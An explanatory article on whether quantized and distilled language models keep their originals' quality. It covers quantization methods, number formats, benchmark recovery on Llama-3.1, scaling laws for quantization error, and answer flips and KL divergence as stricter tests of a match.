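# Do quantized and distilled language models match their originals?

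## How quantization and distillation change a model

Quantization and distillation are two ways to make large language models cheaper to run. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by multiplying its input, layer after layer, by billions of stored numbers called weights. Quantization stores those weights in fewer bits. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller model to imitate the first. Developers who release the resulting models often say that quality has not changed. Whether that is true depends partly on what each technique does to a model and partly on what "has not changed" means.

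*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, more than the 192 GB of memory on Nvidia's B200 graphics processor. At 4 bits, the same weights would need about 88 GB. Smaller weights also speed up answers for a single user, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for each new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

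### Rounding to a grid

A 4-bit code has sixteen patterns, so a weight in 4 bits can take at most sixteen values. The usual procedure lays a grid of evenly spaced points over a group of weights, moves each weight to the nearest point, and stores the number of that point. For the group as a whole it stores one more number, the scale, which is the distance between neighbouring points. In the symmetric form that Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, write out, the largest weight in the group fixes the scale:

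scale = max |w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Here N is the number of bits. For 4 bits the divisor is 7, and the stored integers run from −7 to 7.

For example, four weights might be 0.70, −0.32, 0.04 and −0.11. A scale of 0.1 makes the largest, 0.70, equal to 7. Dividing all four by the scale gives 7, −3.2, 0.4 and −1.1, which round to 7, −3, 0 and −1. When the model runs, it multiplies these integers by the scale and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0 and −0.1. No weight has moved by more than half a step, or 0.05.

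If the group gains a fifth weight of 7.0, the scale rises to 1.0, and the original four come back as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The large weight is still exact, but the other four values are now nearly useless. A value like 7.0 here is called an outlier, and most quantization methods are ways of limiting the error it causes. The simplest way is to give each small block of values its own scale. An outlier then affects only the values in its own block (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022, *LLM.int8()*). The extra scales take up storage.

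Outliers are a severe problem in activations, the numbers a model computes from a particular input, but only a minor one in weights. In models of 6.7 billion weights, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outliers per sequence, all in just six feature dimensions (a feature dimension, or channel, is one position in the list of numbers that represents each token). A method can't simply discard these outliers, because setting the six dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%. Removing the same number of random features raised it by about 0.1%.

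Xiao and colleagues estimate that the outliers are roughly 100 times as large as most activations, which leaves an ordinary channel only two or three of the 256 levels that 8 bits provide when they share a scale. They tested different ways of assigning scales on OPT-66B, a model from Meta. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 69.5% at 16 bits. With 8-bit activations, it fell to 33.1% under a single scale for the whole matrix and to 32.9% under a separate scale for each token. Separate token scales could hardly help, because the outliers sit in the same few channels for every token. A separate scale for each channel raised accuracy to 69.4%. However, channel scales do not suit fast hardware, because matrix multiplication adds up products across channels, and scales that differ between channels cannot be applied after the sum is complete.

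### GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and the calibration set

Rounding every value to its nearest quantization level needs no data and almost no time. Three methods that improve on this appear often in the literature. All three are forms of post-training quantization (PTQ), which quantizes a finished model without further training. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt.

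*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the quantization method of the same name, which rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error. The method aims to keep the layer's output on sample inputs as close as possible to the original, even if individual weights end up further from their old values than plain rounding would leave them. Quantizing a model of 175 billion weights took about four hours on one graphics processor.

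A small share of a model's weights matters far more than the rest, and AWQ identifies them by the size of the activations they multiply. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations in 16 bits lowered it to 11.39, whereas choosing the 1% by the size of the weights lowered it only to 22.37. Mixed precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. In the example above, doubling the weight 0.04 gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. Because its input is halved, the weight then counts as 0.05 instead of the 0 produced by plain rounding.

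SmoothQuant applies similar algebra to activations. It divides each activation channel by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but shifts some of the quantization difficulty from the activations to the weights, which are easier to quantize. At the usual setting, if a channel peaks at 64 and its matching weights peak at 1, the factor is 8 and both then peak at 8.

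Each of these methods runs sample text, called the calibration set, through the model. GPTQ uses the layer inputs that the text produces, AWQ uses only their average size per channel, and SmoothQuant uses their largest values (Xiao and colleagues used 512 random sentences). Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its sample too closely and lose accuracy on other kinds of text. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) found that random tokens sufficed for quantizing the smallest Llama-3.1 model to 8-bit integers, but that larger models needed better text, and that at 4 bits random tokens lowered accuracy. Two 4-bit copies of one model made with the same method may therefore differ in quality if they were calibrated on different text.

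The range of activations changes with the input. A static scheme fixes their scales in advance from the calibration set, while a dynamic scheme recomputes them as the model runs. According to *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026), static scales take less time, but dynamic ones sometimes preserve accuracy better.

### Weights, activations and the attention cache

A developer can quantize weights alone, weights and activations together, or the key-value (KV) cache, which stores the keys and values computed for earlier tokens so the model can reuse them when it produces the next one. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users served at once. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which OPT-175B handles 512 requests together, each with 512 tokens of input and 32 of output, and the cache takes up 1.2 TB, 3.8 times as much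 memory as the weights.

The usual shorthand gives the number of bits for each part. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and KV8 means an 8-bit key-value cache. W4A16 reduces memory use and the time spent reading from memory, but the processor still calculates in 16 bits. W8A8 lets the processor use faster 8-bit arithmetic, which helps most when the model is processing a long prompt or serving many users.

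Weights, activations and the key-value cache differ in how well they tolerate rounding. In *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured kurtosis, a statistic that rises with the number and size of extreme values. For LLaMA2-7B, it was about 5 for the weights, 15 for the cache and 1,167 for the activations. Within the cache, Liu and colleagues found large outliers in a few fixed channels of the keys but no such pattern in the values. Llama-2-13B scored 66.37 at 16 bits on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. With a 2-bit cache that used a separate scale for each group of numbers within a token, it scored 52.93. Grouping the keys by channel and the values by token raised the 2-bit score to 63.53.

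A "4-bit model" usually contains some parts in higher precision. Developers typically leave the embedding tables (which turn tokens into numbers) and the non-linear layers in 16 bits, according to *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026).

### Number formats

The uncompressed baseline model normally uses a 16-bit floating-point format, either BF16 or FP16. A floating-point number uses some bits for an exponent, which sets its size, and the rest for a mantissa, which sets its digits. Floating-point values are therefore closer together near zero and further apart away from it, while integer values are evenly spaced. FP8 and INT8 are the 8-bit floating-point and integer formats. FP8 has two variants, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. *BATQuant* (2026) prefers E4M3 for fine-grained quantization because the extra mantissa bit helps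 more there than the extra range.

A 4-bit floating-point number can take only seven positive values: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, which both use these values but scale them differently. MXFP4 uses one scale for each group of 32 numbers, and that scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses an FP8 scale for each group of 16, and Frumkin and colleagues describe a second scale that covers the whole matrix. The table shows the four earlier weights in each format. Its INT4 row assumes a common arrangement in which each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale.

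| Format | Values per scale | Average bits per value | 0.70, −0.32, 0.04, −0.11 come back as |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 128 | about 4.13 | 0.7, −0.3, 0, −0.1 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 0.75, −0.375, 0.0625, −0.125 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | about 0.70, −0.35, 0.06, −0.12 |

Restricting scales to powers of two can clip the largest weight in a group. If the weight of 7.0 joins the group, the standard MXFP4 rule sets the scale to 1, and since the grid stops at 6, the weight becomes 6. NVFP4 can use a scale near 7/6, which keeps the weight within a few per cent of its original value. Egiazarian and colleagues found larger errors in MXFP4 for this reason. They also found that such small groups already provide much of the benefit of older methods for handling outliers, so some of those methods no longer help. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) likewise attributes NVFP4's advantage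 over MXFP4 during training to its smaller blocks and finer scales.

### Distillation

A quantized model has the same layers and the same number of weights as the original. Distillation produces a different model, the student, which can learn from a teacher's outputs in several ways.

In the simplest arrangement, the teacher writes answers to a large set of prompts, and the student trains on that text as it would on any other. This requires just the teacher's text, so it works with models that outsiders can reach only through a paid service. It also discards information. If the teacher gives the word "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07, the written answer contains only "Canberra", and the student doesn't learn how probable the alternatives were.

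Training on the teacher's token probabilities keeps the information about how probable each alternative token was under the teacher. At each position, the student adjusts its probabilities for all candidate tokens towards the teacher's. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the method is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens.

Distillation can leave a gap between training and use when the student model trains on text that the teacher model wrote. In use, the student must continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Developers can close the gap by having the student write the answers during training and the teacher supply its probabilities for each token. The student then gets correction in the situations its own errors lead to.

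For the question of parity, distillation differs from quantization mainly in the choice of comparison. A quantized model has one obvious original, while a distilled student can be compared with at least three models: its teacher, the model it was before distillation, and another model of its size. For example, a student might score 60 when its teacher scores 75, its starting model 45, and another model of its size 58. The student then reaches 80% of its teacher's score, has gained 15 points from distillation, and scores 2 points higher than the other model of its size. Only the comparison with the teacher is relevant to whether the student can replace it.

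### Recovery, and what a match can mean

Studies of quantization often report recovery, which is the compressed model's score as a percentage of the baseline's. In tests by Kurtić and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74.06 in BF16, the baseline, and 73.55 in FP8, a loss of 0.51 points and a recovery of 99.31%.

Recovery is convenient for comparing models with different scores, but it misleads when scores are low. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions scored in this study so that guessing earns zero, the same model went from 3.7 in BF16 to 5.7 in FP8. That is a recovery of 154%, but it isn't evidence that rounding improved the model's knowledge of science. Averages can also hide uneven losses. The W4A16 copy kept 98.72% of the original's average score but 96.88% of its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

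Any such figure depends on what the compressed model is supposed to match. The weakest standard is an equal average score. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly meet this standard, even though one may be right and the other wrong on as many as 60 questions. A stricter standard is that the models give the same answers to the same questions. One can check this by counting flips, which are items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

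Agreement in output probabilities is an even stricter test. If the baseline gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.40, and the copy gives them 0.90 and 0.10, both models choose A and a benchmark shows no difference. But in ordinary use, systems often choose words at random according to these probabilities, and the baseline would then produce B four times as often as the copy. KL divergence measures such gaps. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call KL divergence and the flip count distance metrics, as opposed to capability metrics such as accuracy. They argue that distance is the better test of a compressed model because the model is meant to stand in for the baseline, not to be more capable. Their argument fits quantization better than distillation, because a student that learned from written answers was not trained to match the teacher's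 probabilities, and its developer may only want it to do its job well.

In the last sense, the two models match if they behave alike in uses that nobody tested. This is probably the sense that matters most to someone about to swap one for the other. Dutta and colleagues point out that a benchmark score may be based on the first token of a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can be a poor guide to how the model writes a page of free text. Close agreement in probabilities is better evidence than an equal score, but it is also measured on particular texts, and rounding errors that are harmless on those texts may cause problems on a longer document or in another language.

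## Benchmark scores after quantization

The strongest evidence that quantization can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged comes from Kurtić and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's 2024 Llama-3.1 models. They compared the instruction-tuned 8B, 70B and 405B models (8, 70 and 405 billion weights) in BF16 with three quantized copies of each: FP8 and INT8 (both W8A8) and INT4 (W4A16).

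Their abstract calls FP8 "effectively lossless across all model scales", puts the loss from INT8 at 1–3%, and describes INT4 as "more competitive than expected". Red Hat, the software company that employs the team, had presented the results in an October 2024 blog post, *We ran over half a million evaluations on quantized LLMs*. According to the post, the quantized models on average "show no discernible differences" from the originals.

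### Llama-3.1 in three formats

The table gives scores on four of the tests. Leaderboard V1 averages scores on school mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Leaderboard V2 has harder tasks, including advanced mathematics and multi-step reasoning, and rescales scores so that guessing earns zero. In Arena-Hard, a model answers 500 open-ended prompts and another language model judges the answers. HumanEval checks whether a model's code works.

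| Model | Format | Leaderboard V1 | Leaderboard V2 | Arena-Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | BF16 | 74.06 | 27.6 | 25.8 | 67.3 |
| 8B | FP8 | 73.55 | 27.9 | 26.8 | 67.3 |
| 8B | INT8 | 74.29 | 28.0 | 27.2 | 67.1 |
| 8B | INT4 | 73.11 | 26.5 | 24.0 | 67.1 |
| 70B | BF16 | 84.40 | 41.7 | 57.0 | 79.7 |
| 70B | FP8 | 84.16 | 41.7 | 57.7 | 80.0 |
| 70B | INT8 | 84.29 | 40.5 | 56.3 | 78.7 |
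| 70B | INT4 | 84.00 | 40.6 | 57.0 | 80.5 |
| 405B | BF16 | 86.79 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 86.8 |
| 405B | FP8 | 86.89 | 48.7 | 66.9 | 87.0 |
| 405B | INT8 | 86.20 | 47.9 | 64.6 | 86.9 |
| 405B | INT4 | 86.78 | 48.2 | 66.5 | 85.1 |

(For the 70B model on Arena-Hard, the paper's main table appears to swap the INT8 and INT4 scores. The values above follow its scores for individual runs.)

The benchmark results support calling FP8 "lossless" about as well as benchmark scores can. Of the twelve FP8 scores, six are above the baseline, three are level with it and three are below, and the largest loss is about half a point. Ten of the twelve INT4 scores are below the baseline, so the loss looks real even though it is usually less than two points. INT8 has the largest single drop, 2.8 points for the 405B model on Arena-Hard. The 95% confidence intervals for that score and its baseline overlap, but overlap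 alone doesn't show that the two models are equal.

The loss in mathematics is larger than the averages suggest. Kurtić and colleagues discuss the lowest recovery on V2 tasks only where the original scored above 40, because recovery is unreliable when scores are low. The worst INT8 recovery on those tasks was 97.8%, but the cut-off excludes the advanced mathematics test at every model size. On that test, the 405B model fell from 38.9 in BF16 to 35.8 in INT8, and the 70B model from 26.1 to 23.9, both recoveries of about 92%. Some of this may be noise, since the 70B model rose to 28.0 in FP8, but the INT8 and INT4 copies scored below the baseline at all three sizes.

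The team also chose its quantization settings based on their results on Leaderboard V1, so the high recovery there (99.75% on average for the 8-bit copies and 99.36% for INT4) is partly a result of the tuning. V2 is the fairer test because it was not used for tuning. Recovery on V2 averaged about 99%, and the lowest was 96.1%, for the 8B model in INT4.

A quantized model's scores depend heavily on how carefully it was quantized. According to Kurtić and colleagues, an earlier study by Lee and colleagues found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower on Leaderboard V2 in INT8 than in FP8. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points with better settings. They also made two INT4 copies of the 8B model, one with GPTQ and one with AWQ. The AWQ copy's average across the leaderboards was only 0.23 points higher than the GPTQ copy's, but on HumanEval it scored 63.0, against 67.1 for the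 GPTQ copy and 67.3 for the original. A developer who looked only at the leaderboards would have missed this loss in coding. The evidence for near-lossless quantization therefore shows what a skilled team can achieve, and another copy in the same format may be worse.

Kurtić and colleagues also compared the wording of the quantized models' answers with that of the originals. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, so an exact copy should produce the same text. ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 for the quantized 70B and 405B models and 0.62 for the 8B ones. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, averaged 0.56 for the larger models and 0.46 for the 8B ones. Two measures that compare meaning using other neural networks gave scores between 0.92 and 0.96. The quantized models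 seem to have expressed much the same content in noticeably different words, but the meaning scores are hard to interpret without a score for two unrelated models answering the same prompts.

### Four-bit formats on newer models

The Llama-3.1 models are all dense, which means they use every weight to produce every token. Many large models since then have been mixtures of experts (MoE), which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In February 2026, Red Hat published results for both kinds in *Accelerating large language models with NVFP4 quantization*, for models from 8B to more than 400B. The largest were Llama-4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token.

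Red Hat reports that quantized models with 7B to 14B parameters keep about 95–98% of their original benchmark scores, those near 30B keep 97–99%, and those between 70B and 235B keep about 99%. Llama-3.1-8B lost somewhat more than the other small models, while the Qwen models of 8B and 14B stayed near 98%. Qwen3-235B's scores changed by less than 1% on most of the seven benchmarks Red Hat shows.

In 2024, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that quantizing both weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4) destroyed the performance of most models they tested. The main difference is probably the scaling. Li and colleagues used a single scale for all of a token's activations, whereas NVFP4 uses a separate scale for every 16 values.

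Red Hat's figures are for the models it released. For some of the smaller ones, the company tried several recipes and released the simplest one that met its accuracy targets, so someone else's first attempt might do worse.

How much accuracy a model loses at 4 bits also depends on the number format and the quantization method. Frumkin and colleagues tested two formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, on six models with 4-bit weights and activations. In MXFP4, raising the activations to 6 bits improved accuracy by 1.74%, and raising the weights to 6 bits as well added another 1.26%, for a total of about 3%. They also tried rotation, which mixes channels so that an outlier in one spreads across several. Rotation in blocks of 32 raised accuracy by 1.17% in MXFP4 but lowered it by 0.45% in NVFP4. GPTQ raised accuracy by 1.32% in MXFP4 and 0.78% in NVFP4.

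It remains unclear whether MoE models tolerate quantization unusually well. Red Hat calls their robustness exceptionally strong and credits the range of values that NVFP4 can express. Li and colleagues had earlier found that Mixtral-8x7B, an early MoE model, was nearly as sensitive to quantization as 7B dense models, although at 16 bits it performed about as well as the dense LLaMA2-70B. The two findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues went down to 3 and 2 bits, where differences in sensitivity are easier to see, while Red Hat tested much larger models in a single 4-bit format. Red Hat also found recovery of about 99% for large dense models, so size alone could explain its MoE results.

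### Why larger models usually lose less

Larger models generally keep more of their original benchmark scores when developers quantize only the weights. On Leaderboard V2, Llama-3.1 in INT4 recovered 96.1% of its original score at 8B, 97.4% at 70B and 98.9% at 405B. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models that Nvidia trained in NVFP4 from the start rather than quantized after training. The smaller of two models had a loss (prediction error) within 1% of its BF16 counterpart's, and the larger model's gap was smaller.

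Li and colleagues attribute larger models' greater tolerance of quantization to outliers becoming rarer among the weights as models grow. Their measurements support this for OPT, where kurtosis, a measure of outliers, fell from 13.2 at 1.3B to 5.2 at 66B. But in LLaMA2 it barely changed, from 4.9 at 7B to 4.8 at 70B, although the 70B model tolerated 3-bit weights much better. Something else must contribute, and one plausible explanation is that larger models have more spare capacity to absorb small errors.

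Activations show the opposite trend. Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerated activation quantization less well, and in OPT the kurtosis of activations rose from 545 at 1.3B to 4,945 at 66B. The INT8 results for Llama-3.1 fit this pattern. The 8B model lost nothing on the leaderboards, but the 70B model lost enough that Kurtić and colleagues had to add SmoothQuant. At 405B, the INT4 copy scored higher than the INT8 copy on both leaderboards even though its weights had half as many bits, presumably because its activations stayed at 16 bits. FP8 did not have this problem, and apparently NVFP4 didn't either, since Red Hat's largest models did best with it.

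### Three bits and two bits

With ordinary post-training quantization, models perform about as well as their originals down to roughly 4 bits. Li and colleagues tested 11 model families, ranging from 125 million to 180 billion weights. On basic language tasks, most models lost less than 2% with 4-bit weights. At 3 bits, the small models in every family did noticeably worse, and at 2 bits, most models did much worse regardless of size. On LAMBADA, a language-understanding test, LLaMA2-7B's score fell sharply at 3 bits, while LLaMA2-70B's fell only slightly.

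A quantized model that no longer matches its original can still be the best choice for a given amount of memory, at least on some tasks. LLaMA2-70B at 3 bits takes up about 27 GB, roughly as much as LLaMA2-13B at 16 bits, and it scored higher on RACE, a test of reading comprehension.

These models date from 2022 to early 2024, and most had much less training text than is now usual. This could matter because two research groups have found that models trained on more data lose more when quantized.

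### Does more training make a model harder to quantize?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters (another word for weights), on between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens. They quantized the models after training and measured how much the loss rose. For models trained in 16 bits, they fitted this relation:

added loss = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

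D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight after quantization, and C a constant. Doubling the training data raises the added loss by about 42%. Doubling the model's size lowers it by about 21%, and using one fewer bit per weight multiplies it by about 5.4.

More training data improves the original model, but by less and less, while the damage from quantization keeps growing. Past some point, further training makes the quantized model worse even as the original continues to improve. Kumar and colleagues derive this critical amount of data from their formula. With their constants, each extra bit multiplies it by about 5.4, so it is roughly 850 times as large at 8 bits as at 4. They conclude that the effect is irrelevant in practice at 8 bits. It starts to matter at around 5 bits for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. They put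 Llama-3-8B at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, while about 20 makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers train small models on more data than that because small models are cheaper to run.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar result by another route. They took checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, of six models from the open Pythia family, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. They made more than 1,500 quantized versions at 2, 3 and 4 bits and fitted this relation:

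added loss = 0.017 × D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.50)

The effect of data is nearly the same as in the first formula. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the added loss by about 4.9, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by another 9.3. At 4 bits, the formula predicts an added loss of 0.2 after 4.5 trillion training tokens for a 7B model, 17 trillion for a 70B model and 48 trillion for a 405B model. An added loss of 0.2 means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 20% on average. At 3 bits, a 7B model would reach this point after only 0.3 trillion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

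That prediction extends the formula to nearly 500 times the 206 billion tokens it was fitted on, and there is reason to doubt the formula even with less extrapolation. For a model with the size and training data of Llama-3-8B, it predicts that 4-bit quantization adds about 0.4 to the loss, which would lower the correct token's probability by about a third. This is hard to reconcile with Llama-3.1-8B keeping 96–99% of its leaderboard scores in INT4. Loss and benchmark scores are different measures, and Ouyang and colleagues did refit their constants for Llama and Qwen, but the constants from Pythia are clearly unsuitable for predicting how a current model will perform.

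Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both groups confused the effect of more data with that of the learning rate, the setting that determines how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training. When it falls gradually, a later checkpoint has seen more data and also has a lower learning rate, so it is difficult to tell which makes it fragile.

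Researchers can separate the effect of more training data from that of a falling learning rate in some newer models, because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end. One is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate began to fall. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. The resulting models had similar quantization errors. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the error grew with data under the original schedule. Under the constant-then-falling schedule, it stayed stable for the 160-million-parameter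 model and grew more slowly for one with 70 million.

Kumar and colleagues repeated their test on their smallest model with a different learning-rate schedule and still found that damage grew with training data. But the learning rate fell steadily in that schedule too, so the check doesn't rule out the learning rate as the cause. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that early checkpoints survive rounding because their weights are still changing a lot between steps, while late checkpoints depend on small adjustments that rounding erases. The learning rate controls the size of those changes, so this explanation fits the learning rate at least as well as it fits the data.

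The evidence from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues is stronger for current models, since it covers training runs of up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. It suggests that models don't become steadily harder to quantize as their training datasets grow. Quantization can still damage heavily trained models, because nearly all finished models have been through the fall in learning rate that causes the damage. Later stages of training also affect the size of the loss. At 3 bits, SmolLM3 lost less after its developers trained it on longer texts, and more after they trained it on general reasoning. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the damage. Two models of the same size and with the same amount of training data can therefore lose different amounts when quantized, and the only way to find out how much is to test the finished model.

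### What the test suites leave out

Most of the leaderboard questions are short English prompts that the model answers by choosing an option or writing a brief reply. Kurtić and colleagues also included RULER, which has inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Average recovery on it was at least 98%, but running it on the 405B model was too expensive. They also tested distilled reasoning models, which write much longer answers. They did not quantize the attention cache, and they acknowledge that accuracy losses could vary considerably between languages. Red Hat's averages for NVFP4 cover only the two leaderboards and HumanEval, and Kumar and colleagues measured only loss, not performance on downstream tasks.

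Average scores can hide larger losses on individual tasks. The 405B model in INT8 lost 0.6 points on Leaderboard V1 and 0.8 on V2, but 3.1 on advanced mathematics, the figure that matters most to someone who needs a model for mathematics. Even if the score on a single test is unchanged, the quantized model may not get the same questions right.

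## Equal scores, different answers

A quantized model's score stays the same when its gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. If b is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and h the share that go from wrong to right, then

change in score = h − b

flip rate = h + b

A benchmark table usually lets readers work out only the change in score, which can hide many changed answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gives an extreme example, a model with 7 billion weights that was quantized with GPTQ in 2023. A public archive held both versions' results on 198 questions from one subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The quantized model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong, so accuracy was unchanged even though 68 of the 198 answers (34%) had flipped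 between right and wrong. Such an exact balance is more likely to arise by chance on a short test, and Singh offers the case to illustrate how flips can cancel out, not as a typical result.

### Flips in Llama 2 and Yi

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed the flip rate as a measure for compressed language models. They tested five chat models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, with 6 and 34 billion. The six quantization schemes were GPTQ with 8-bit and with 4-bit weights, AWQ with 4-bit weights, SmoothQuant in W8A8, and the 8-bit and 4-bit modes of bitsandbytes, a widely used software library. The seven tasks covered academic knowledge, school science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives MMLU results for two of the models, with score changes in points.

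| Scheme | 7B: change in score | 7B: flip rate | 70B: change in score | 70B: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

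Dutta and colleagues summarize the accuracy changes as 0–2% and the flip rates as up to 13.6%. The model with the highest flip rate lost slightly more than 2 points of accuracy, but most of the others lost less than 1. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights kept flips close to zero on every task.

Answers flipped more often on harder tasks. In the 4-bit bitsandbytes mode, the five models flipped on about 6–11% of MMLU questions but only 4–7% of those in PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% both at 16 bits and in 8-bit bitsandbytes, but 12.4% of its answers flipped.

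These figures leave out questions on which a model changed from one wrong answer to another. Counting those would raise the flip rates on MMLU by about 43%.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way because it is also an average. Dutta and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama-2-13B and its quantized copies gave to each token of a text, and found roughly equal increases and decreases.

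### Why gains nearly offset losses

Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they spoil, which seems odd. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Most of the models also started with more right answers than wrong ones, so there were more answers to spoil than to correct.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by the margin, which is the probability of a model's most probable option minus that of the second most probable. Rounding shifts all the probabilities a little, which can swap the top two options if the margin is narrow but not if it is wide. Margins are narrower when the model is wrong. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on questions it got wrong. Its wrong answers therefore changed more often in the 4-bit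 bitsandbytes copy, where 13.2% of them changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

By their figures, the baseline would get 632 of 1,000 MMLU questions right and 368 wrong. Then 32 of the right answers become wrong, about 24 of the wrong answers become right, and another 25 wrong answers change to a different wrong option. So 56 questions flip between right and wrong, but the score falls by only 8 questions, or 0.8 points.

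About half of the wrong answers that changed became right, although a random choice among the three remaining options would be right only a third of the time. Presumably the correct option was often the model's second choice, and so the most likely to replace its first.

### Flip rates in public test records

To see how common this is, Singh assembled an "atlas" of 1,707 pairs, each consisting of a quantized model and its baseline tested on one task. The baselines range from 1.3 to 405 billion weights.

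Singh could use only models with published question-by-question results. Most of the pairs come from the archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which people had submitted both an original 2023 model and a quantized version of it. The rest come from Red Hat's own tests of its quantized Llama-3.1 models. He excluded pairs whose models had received different prompts. He describes the result as a record of the evidence in circulation, not a representative sample of quantized models.

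| Source | Pairs | Median flip rate | Median change in score, up or down | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community models, 2023 | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points | 5.2 |
| Red Hat's Llama-3.1 models | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points | 5.2 |
| All | 1,707 | 12.0% | 2.2 points | 5.4 |

In 145 of the pairs, the quantized model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline. 128 of those pairs still contained flips, and half of the 145 had a flip rate of at least 7.2%.

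Red Hat's models flip answers about a third as often as the community ones. Singh attributes this to better methods, which is plausible, but Red Hat's models are also newer, and some are much larger or use 8-bit formats. All of these differences would reduce flips.

The ratio of about five depends on the length of the test, so it is not a fixed property of quantization. Suppose that 12% of answers flip and that each flip is equally likely to go either way. On a test of 100 questions, the score would typically move by about 3.5 points by chance alone. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would move by about 0.35 points, and the ratio would be ten times as large. Many of the tests in the atlas are short. Still, the atlas shows that, in this public record, a small change in score usually comes with a much larger number of changed answers.

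### KL divergence

Unlike the flip count, KL divergence also registers shifts in probability that leave the answer unchanged. At one position in a text, it is

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the baseline gives a token, and q is the probability the quantized model gives it. With the natural logarithm (ln), the unit is the nat. The table shows the calculation for a vocabulary of three tokens.

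| Token | Baseline (p) | Quantized (q) | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.108 |
| blue | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.081 |
| green | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.027 |

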